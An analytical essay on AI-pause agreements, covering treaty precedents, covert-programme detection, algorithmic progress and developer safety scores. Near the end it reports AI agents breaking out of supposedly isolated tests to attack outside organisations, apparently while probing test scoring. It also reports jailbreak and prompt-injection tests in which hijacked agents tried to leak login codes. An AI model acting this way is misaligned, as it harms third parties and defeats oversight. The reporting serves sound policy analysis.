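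The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to answer that question in a 2016 study, which CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, given its circumstances. They then matched members with similar non-members, much as Simmons and Hopkins did for the IMF. A country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

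This evidence is strong by the field's low standards. Of the 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. Their matching could miss hidden differences between members and non-members, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to conceal that. They calculated that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse the result, but a smaller one could still mean that they overestimated the treaty's effect.

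Even if the estimate is right, it is consistent with a selection effect. A treaty could prevent five out of six programmes, with the sixth run by the most determined government, which is roughly what Miller found for sanctions.

CSIS also describes a government that inherits the treaty from its predecessor and regrets it. Such a government may want nuclear weapons but hesitate to expel the inspectors, because that would reveal its plans to every country that might stop it. The biological treaty had no inspectors to expel, so it could not have restrained anyone in this way. This may be the best reason to think that even imperfect inspections would strengthen an AI agreement, as long as they began before any party wanted to leave.

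### How well the comparison holds for AI

The nuclear treaty let the strongest states keep their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop others, including their own allies, from getting any. An AI halt would require the two leading countries to stop, and no stronger country could make them. An AI agreement is easier to monitor than the nuclear one because it involves only a few capable states rather than dozens of potential builders, but the record of those dozens is weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would behave.

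The five cases also differ in how easily outsiders could detect a violation. Violations involving CFC-11 were the easiest to detect, because the gas spreads around the world and anyone with the right instruments can measure it without permission. Weapons-grade nuclear material is hard to make, and Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Biological weapons work is the hardest to tell from civilian work.

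How easily a violation of an AI agreement can be detected depends on the kind of work. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a nuclear plant, but a forbidden training run inside it emits nothing that a distant monitoring station could sample. Research on methods is more like biological research, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building. A finished model is the hardest to track, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

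Baker is fairly optimistic about verifying rules on AI that needs large numbers of chips. He thinks the foreseeable verification problems could become no harder than those governments managed in nuclear arms control, but only with substantial preparation. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need an early, incomplete inspection system that they could strengthen quickly when they had the will, just as each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

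That growth was slow. The Additional Protocol came 27 years after the NPT took effect, and governments saw the need for it only after Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon. Algorithmic progress may leave AI inspectors far less time to learn from their mistakes.

The time it took to expose the violations is also discouraging. If a programme has the same chance *d* of exposure each year, it lasts 1/*d* years on average before anyone finds it, so the durations of the four cases of cheating give a crude estimate of *d* when enforcement is weak.

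| Violation | Years before exposure | Who or what exposed it | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 17 | A scientist who fled | 6% |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 9 | Defeat in war | 11% |
| German training in the Soviet Union | 5 | A newspaper | 20% |
| CFC-11 production | 5 | Air measurements | 20% |

At these rates, a covert programme that needed two years would have a 64 to 88 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the sample is biased because it omits programmes that were never found and some that ended early. Satellites and commercial data have also improved a great deal since the 1980s. But routine inspections under these agreements exposed none of the four programmes, so an AI agreement would have to do considerably better than its predecessors to catch a two-year project in time.

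The most serious difference is how much harm one violator can do. Illegal foam makers slowed the recovery of the ozone layer a little, and the five years it took to notice them were tolerable. Nuclear-armed hold-outs are more dangerous, but other countries have deterred them for decades. If a single AI system could kill everyone, a treaty as successful as the NPT would not be good enough, since North Korea signed it, left and built nuclear weapons.

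## Who reaches dangerous capabilities first

A covert programme's chance of finishing undetected depends on how long it needs to reach the dangerous capability threshold. That time depends on how far the threshold lies beyond the best models that existed when the leaders stopped, how many chips the programme has, and how quickly its methods improve. A state that develops AI openly faces the same technical problem, but other states know about its work from the start and only have to decide whether to stop it.

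### An illustrative calculation

*Plan A* assumes a covert programme with 500,000 H100e. At 10^15 operations a second for each chip and 40 per cent use, the programme would perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. If reaching the threshold with today's methods took 10^29 operations, it would fall short by a factor of about 58.

A hidden programme that can't get more chips has to rely on better methods to reduce the compute it needs. Methods that improve threefold every year cut that compute to a third after one year and a ninth after two. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a programme that needs *G* times the compute it has will have enough after ln *G* / ln *g* years. The table also gives the chance that the programme stays hidden for that long, assuming inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year.

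| Yearly improvement in methods | Years to close a 58-fold gap | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 10 | 3% |
| 3x | 3.7 | 27% |
| 6x | 2.3 | 44% |
| 10x | 1.8 | 53% |

The final training run would add another 100 days.

The figure of 10^29 is made up for the example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, acknowledges that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If 10^27 is enough, the programme in the example could reach that in its first 100 days. Above that, each tenfold increase in the required size adds 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, or 1.3 years if they improve sixfold.

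Removing chips from the programme has the same effect as raising the threshold, so confiscating nine tenths of them would also delay it by 2.1 years at the threefold rate. Smaller cuts would cause little delay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scenario's creators think governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of today's world total would be about 300,000 H100e, and a programme of that size would finish less than six months after one with 500,000.

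The example is too favourable to the programme in several ways. It puts every chip into one training run, leaving none for the experiments that produce better methods. That many H100s would also need several hundred megawatts of power, which is hard to hide in one place, so the programme would probably scatter them. Training across distant sites is possible but still primitive. The largest successful attempt reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chips also fail. If the programme lost a fifth of them every year and could not replace them, it would need 4.6 years instead of 3.7 at the threefold rate, and 22 years instead of 10 at the 1.5x rate.

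### How quickly do methods improve?

Who reaches dangerous capabilities first depends more on the rate of algorithmic progress than on anything else in the example, and estimates of that rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that roughly agree, at 3x to 4x a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a central estimate of 6x. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

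*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Comparisons of models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's gain through compute alone, a developer would have needed *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

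The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Two generations imply progress of 4x or 5x a year, and the third implies 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The programme in the example would finish in about a year at 50x and never at 1x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60x. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

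Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. MIRI's author included them because followers do learn from existing models, and so measured the rate of *catch-up*, meaning how quickly others can repeat a leader's achievement more cheaply. Catch-up can be much faster than the rate at which new methods advance the frontier.

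Epoch AI's data on individual models include an example of catch-up. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148, apparently with about one eleventh of the training compute. But Epoch AI calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and small errors in a few such figures can change a catch-up estimate a great deal.

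MIRI's results are noisy, ranging from 2x a year at one capability level to 30,000x at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suspected that two models were responsible, because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The reader withdrew the claim about the two models but still thought the method overestimated progress. The reader and the author disagreed less than it seemed, since the reader's own forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold improvement.

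Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, but the author admits these numbers might be somewhat arbitrary. Better training data may account for most of the improvement, so "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer. Some of that data comes from stronger models, so a programme without access to a stronger model may improve more slowly.

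### A small programme working alone

These estimates all measure the progress of thousands of researchers who could borrow each other's ideas and whose employers bought more chips every year. An isolated team of a few hundred people with a fixed stock of hidden chips would probably progress more slowly, perhaps much more slowly.

The catch-up rate is especially misleading for a covert programme in a leading country. It probably has access to its country's best models, so it has little catching up to do. To get from the frozen frontier to the threshold, it would have to make new advances, with nobody ahead to copy. MIRI's 20x is therefore the wrong figure for the example, and the estimates of 3x to 10x are better starting points.

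*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers eventually catch up with large ones because much of the field's progress is shared. Secret innovations can delay this, but small developers still catch up unless shared progress falls to zero. A halt that stopped both research and publication would bring shared progress close to zero.

Better methods may also help a programme less if it can't grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, about the scale of large models, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. If most progress is like this, larger developers gain more from the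 same idea, and limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

That extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, so it is far from conclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once a developer has too little compute to use them. But it points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they were working at large scales. Developers under a halt would look for methods that suit the chips they have. A programme with 500,000 H100e could still use most methods that work at today's scale, while one with 10,000 would have more trouble.

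An isolated programme could move faster if legitimate research continues and companies publish it, because the programme can use the results without doing the research itself. *Plan A*'s rule that companies publish all their research spreads power more widely among legitimate developers, but it also lets a hidden programme progress at nearly the worldwide rate.

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as large training runs, because research can reduce the computation that training requires. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. In a year, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/500,000 of the threshold in the example. If the computation required fell by a factor of 3 each year, the gap would take 12 years to close. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, the gap would close in less than 6.

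The programme could also use AI systems to do the research. If they tripled how fast it found improvements, each year would bring three years' progress, and a yearly gain of 3x would become 27x. The 58-fold gap would close in 1.2 years instead of 3.7, and the chance of staying hidden long enough would rise from 27 to about 64 per cent. Such systems would be especially useful to a hidden programme because it can't recruit openly.

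Analysts disagree about whether AI can speed up research this much without more chips. In the model most of them use, the answer depends on how much software progress an increase in research effort produces. If this return is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without new hardware. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. The estimates also mostly leave out the possibility that new methods need large experiments, which would hold back AI researchers as much as human ones. A covert programme would reach that limit sooner than most, because running the AI researchers would also take up chips.

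### A lag of a few months

The best evidence on how far followers are behind comes from open-weight models, which can be downloaded and in which Chinese companies lead. In the newest measurement on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, whose weights companies keep private, at hacking. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai thought it capable enough at hacking to delay its release by two weeks for extra safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

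AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had found for earlier open models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out in June, but considered it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

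For general capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of 4 months in the first part of 2026, compared with about 3 months in October 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind. The choice of tests may explain the difference. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, presumably because some developers train for tests they know about. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the lag.

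A developer that trails the leaders by six months catches up about six months after they stop. Scher and colleagues therefore think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect an agreement between the two countries, without global enforcement, to last until the next closest developer catches up, "likely in a couple of years".

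A follower that catches up with the frozen frontier must still make the remaining progress to the threshold. Suppose the leaders would have needed two more years to get there, and a follower six months behind takes half a year to catch up. If it then continues at the leaders' old pace, it reaches the threshold after 2.5 years in total. At half that pace it takes 4.5 years, and at a tenth of that pace it takes 20.5. The lag adds only six months in each case, so the arrival date depends much more on the follower's pace after it takes the lead.

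On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. They estimate that better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year if compute had stayed fixed. A follower that couldn't buy more chips would therefore move at roughly half the frontier's old pace, provided it improved its methods as quickly as the leaders had. That assumption is generous, since the follower would have just lost the models it used to copy.

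### Three candidates

The hold-outs and cheats who might keep building AI under a weak agreement differ mainly in how many chips they have. The table compares a small non-party with 10,000 H100e, the covert programme from the example, and China after it openly leaves the agreement. China is assumed to use the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are on its territory. Each puts all its chips into a single 100-day run, and the threshold is again 10^29 operations with today's methods.

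| Candidate | Compute gap | Years at 1.5x | Years at 3x | Years at 6x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open non-party | 2,900-fold | 20 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Covert programme in a major power | 58-fold | 10 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| China, after leaving openly | 16-fold | 6.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

These times are only useful for comparison, and the three would not improve their methods at the same rate.

The small non-party could get close to the frozen frontier quickly. It could download a model that is a few months behind. Astral Codex Ten expects open models to match Anthropic's Mythos within 6 to 12 months if present trends hold. The non-party could also train its own models. Suppose the frontier stood at 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4. At MIRI's catch-up rate of 20x a year, a state with 10,000 H100e would need about 11 months to match it.

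After that, a small non-party would still need a further 200-fold increase, with nobody ahead of it to copy. That would take nearly five years at 3x a year, or 13 years at 1.5x, which seems the more realistic rate for a country with few chips and few researchers. The parties would be able to see its work throughout. The non-party is therefore unlikely to be first unless the threshold is close to the existing frontier or the parties keep publishing methods that work on small numbers of chips.

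A covert programme in a major power starts with far more chips, but it has to stay hidden. In the example, with a 30 per cent chance of detection each year, it would finish only if it improved its methods at close to the recent worldwide rate or had help from AI researchers. Its odds are better under a weak agreement. If the yearly chance of detection is 10 per cent, a programme that needs 3.7 years has a 68 per cent chance of staying hidden until it finishes.

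A major power that leaves the agreement openly could reach dangerous capabilities fastest. It no longer has to hide its chips, so it can connect them, make more and recruit whoever it likes. If China's stock of compute doubled every year while its methods improved threefold, the gap would shrink sixfold a year and China would get there in 1.6 years instead of 2.5. A government could speed this up by pooling its companies' resources. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that an American national project could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years.

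But an open departure would also release everyone else from the halt. Suppose that China left and other countries restarted six months later, with half of the 17 million H100e outside China in one project. Their gap would be only 3.4-fold, and would close in 1.1 years if it shrank threefold each year. They would therefore reach dangerous capabilities about 1.6 years after China left. China would take 2.5 years if it got no new chips, and about as long as the other countries if its compute doubled every year. An American departure would be different, because no other country has enough chips to overtake the United States.

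On the table's figures, working with 500,000 hidden chips instead of 1.8 million in the open would delay China by about 14 months at 3x a year, but its competitors would stay stopped for as long as they didn't know. A government that expected to lose an open race might accept that delay. The United States would have less reason to, since it could leave the agreement openly and probably still win.

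## Whether the remaining developers are less careful

Who reaches dangerous capabilities first matters more if the remaining developers are less careful. Bostrom feared that they would be less scrupulous, and he could be right for several reasons. Governments that refuse to sign may care less about the risks. A secret programme may lose the checks that keep an open one safe, and a developer with few chips or a late start may skip precautions to catch up.

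### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison of safety practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0. The table also gives scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used fewer indicators.

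| Company | Country | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.06 | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.62 | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Not graded | 0.87 | C- | F |
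| xAI | US | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But the best and worst American companies are 2 points apart, about twice the gap between the two averages.

Companies also score higher on the index if they disclose more. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little, and that it has to accept official reports without verifying them. Answering its survey also counts towards a company's score. Four of the five American companies answered, but only one of the three Chinese companies did. The grades for current harms depend more on test results and known incidents than on published policies. On those grades, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just below OpenAI and Google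 DeepMind, and well above Meta and xAI.

No developer scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. This is the area closest to the purpose of a halt. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it.

### Tests of Chinese models

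American government tests also suggest that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, though the gap may be narrowing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. The testers used *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that, with jailbreaks anyone could find online, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden uses in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models.

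The testers also tried to hijack AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, by planting instructions in the material the agents were working on. DeepSeek's R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of these tests, compared with 4 per cent for American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that no hijacking attacks worked, even when testers used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each task. The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. A week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber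 Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting hacking work either.

The comparison is slightly uneven because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. The results reasonably reflect what the public can do with each model, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its refusals, but they don't measure how safe Z.ai's own service is. There have also been few tests. A former State Department official writing in Just Security calls American testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic", and recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week but the results then stayed inside the government for months.

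A larger problem is that these tests mostly measure how easily a stranger can misuse a released model. A state building superintelligence in secret wouldn't release it, and the main danger would be that its own staff lost control of it. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported from its own monitoring of leading models that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Better refusals are therefore weak evidence that a developer could control a much more capable system.

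### Promises on both sides

Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 signed further commitments on AI agents in February 2026. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek had not joined the second round of general commitments. It also found that no Chinese company had kept its promises from the 2024 Seoul summit, where developers pledged to write frameworks for managing severe risks. By mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute still could not find a published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

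Alibaba and Huawei helped write a national framework on AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with the rules. Those rules are mostly about politically sensitive content, and much less about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If the Chinese government became seriously worried about losing control of AI, the country's companies might have to change quickly.

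American companies have published more but have gone back on some of it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Companies that take this position might obey a strong agreement but still race without one.

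### Fear without trust

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI must remain "always under human control" and called for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

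It is less clear what he meant. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she sees no clear sign that China's leaders share the worries of international AI-safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks Beijing takes the subject more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier, but can't say whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but not the one about loss of control, though this may mean nothing because the summary leaves out much else.

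People in Chinese policy circles had raised this worry before. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned a year earlier that AI able to improve itself might escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. At Davos in January 2025, one of China's seven most senior officials had warned against unrestrained AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). China may also be less set on superintelligence than its rivals fear. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for human-level general AI, although some Chinese companies are.

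In the same speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. A government that suspects Washington of using safety as a pretext to hold it back may refuse to sign, or refuse inspectors, even if it fears the technology. It would keep building, but that fear would give it its own reason to be careful.

In the United States, the gap between companies and government runs the opposite way. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his country would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Yet the three developers with the best safety scores are American. If the United States stayed out and everyone else stopped, the average score of active developers would rise from 1.27 to 1.78. If China were the only hold-out, the average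 would fall to 0.74. Whether the remaining developers are less careful therefore depends on which country refuses to sign.

### What a hidden programme loses

Outsiders can't test a covert programme's models or find mistakes in its safety work. The programme can read what others publish, but there may be less to read if the agreement also restricts research. It also has trouble reporting its own failures, as the Soviet Union did after the Sverdlovsk accident.

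Hiring is also harder. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how Beijing might keep a powerful model secret. China has few star AI researchers, they know each other well, and many have worked abroad, which could make the security services wary of them. In the scenario, the state vets researchers from an existing company and takes away their passports. Such a programme would probably choose people more for loyalty than for concern about safety. It would also have to treat anyone who complained about safety as a possible informer.

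The political leaders overseeing a secret programme might hear little criticism of it. One ChinaTalk contributor notes that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government on AI also has a stake in the industry. In an open programme, foreign testers and rival companies can contradict these experts.

These losses are real, but the checks on open companies are weaker than they look. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". If a model is most dangerous before its release, an open company may face little more outside scrutiny then than a secret one.

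A state programme could also be safer in some ways. It has no customers waiting for a product and no investors to impress, and it may protect its models better against theft. Officials may be slow to approve anything that could go wrong. In another of ChinaTalk's scenarios, civil servants ordered to evaluate a model before deployment keep evaluating it because none of them wants to be blamed for releasing it.

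But a covert programme has its own reason to hurry, because it could be detected at any time. Another six months of safety work carries a 16 per cent chance of exposure if the yearly chance of detection is 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent. Better inspections therefore make a covert programme less likely to finish, but may make one that does finish less careful.

ChinaTalk's contributors put the chance that Beijing keeps its first model of this kind secret at 10 to 45 per cent. Their estimates are for a government hoarding a model when there is no treaty to break. The case that secrecy makes AI development more dangerous rests mostly on reasoning and on precedents from other weapons, so no one knows how large the added danger is.

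### A race with fewer runners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

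A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A higher *μ* means capability matters more to winning and cutting corners matters less.

Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others are doing. For *n* teams, the answer depends on what they know, and *s* can never exceed 1:

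- If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risks.
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With that much safety, the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake.

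The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. Teams have an extra reason to cut corners when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. Secrecy can therefore make the race safer in the model, although Armstrong and colleagues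 warn that it also makes trust and agreements harder.

They did not consider teams dropping out, but the effect follows from their assumptions. Suppose the three most capable of five teams stop, and everyone knows everyone's capability. The fourth team's lead over the fifth is, on average, as large as the first team's lead over the second was, so the risk stays at 67 per cent when *e* is 1. The 42 per cent in the table doesn't apply because it is for two teams of any strength, while these two are both weak and likely to be close in capability.

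If each team knows only its own capability, the two remaining teams are more reckless because they are weaker, but more careful because they have fewer rivals. At *e* = 1 the two effects cancel out and the risk is again 67 per cent. At *e* = 0.5 the risk rises from 44 to 56 per cent, because there was less rivalry to remove.

In this model, if four of the five teams stop, the last one has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk drops to zero. But if two teams hold out and race each other, the agreement may achieve nothing.

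That conclusion depends on every team fearing disaster equally and knowing how to prevent it. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary won't spend time on precautions just because it has time to spare. A lone remaining developer may also still be racing if it expects the others to restart once they see its progress.

Some evidence suggests that developers with fewer resources do less safety work. Several people in China told Asia Society that American chip controls leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. They want the controls lifted, but the shortage is real. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Yet xAI, which trained one of the largest known models, scored lower on safety than both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers found no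 sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation.

### Break-ins by the leaders' own agents

The two companies at the top of the safety index both had AI agents break into other organisations' systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

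On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

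Evidence collection for the safety index ended on 3 June, after the first of Anthropic's break-ins but before anyone outside knew about them, so Anthropic's grade couldn't reflect them. Other companies may also have had failures that nobody has reported, so these incidents don't show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones. They do show that the developers with the best safety records can lose control of their systems, and that a victim may notice first. If a covert programme's agents attacked an outside company, the victim might expose the programme.

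Developers that join an agreement therefore cannot be assumed to be safe. In the earlier example of five developers, suppose that each of the four that joined had a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 2. The total risk without an agreement would be about 19 per cent a year instead of 9. The remaining developer would then cancel the benefit of stopping the other four only if its own risk reached about 19 per cent a year, more than twice the earlier threshold of 9.

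## Measures to prevent the shift, and what they cost

The parties to an agreement can try to hold back whoever is still building AI by refusing to sell them chips, making joining more attractive, threatening their data centres, or designing the agreement so that a hidden programme falls behind. These measures address different problems (staying out, leakage and secret cheating), and all of them create new dangers.

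### Keeping chips from outsiders

Scher and colleagues rely mainly on denial in the draft agreement they published for MIRI in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the trillion-parameter run described earlier. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to a declared facility.

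Parties could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to non-parties. They would also deny non-parties the machines that make AI chips, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties could still rent chips inside the coalition, under the same monitoring as everyone else, though Scher and colleagues say the parties could stop this if necessary. These rules work directly against leakage. They also discourage staying out, because a state would have to join to get new chips.

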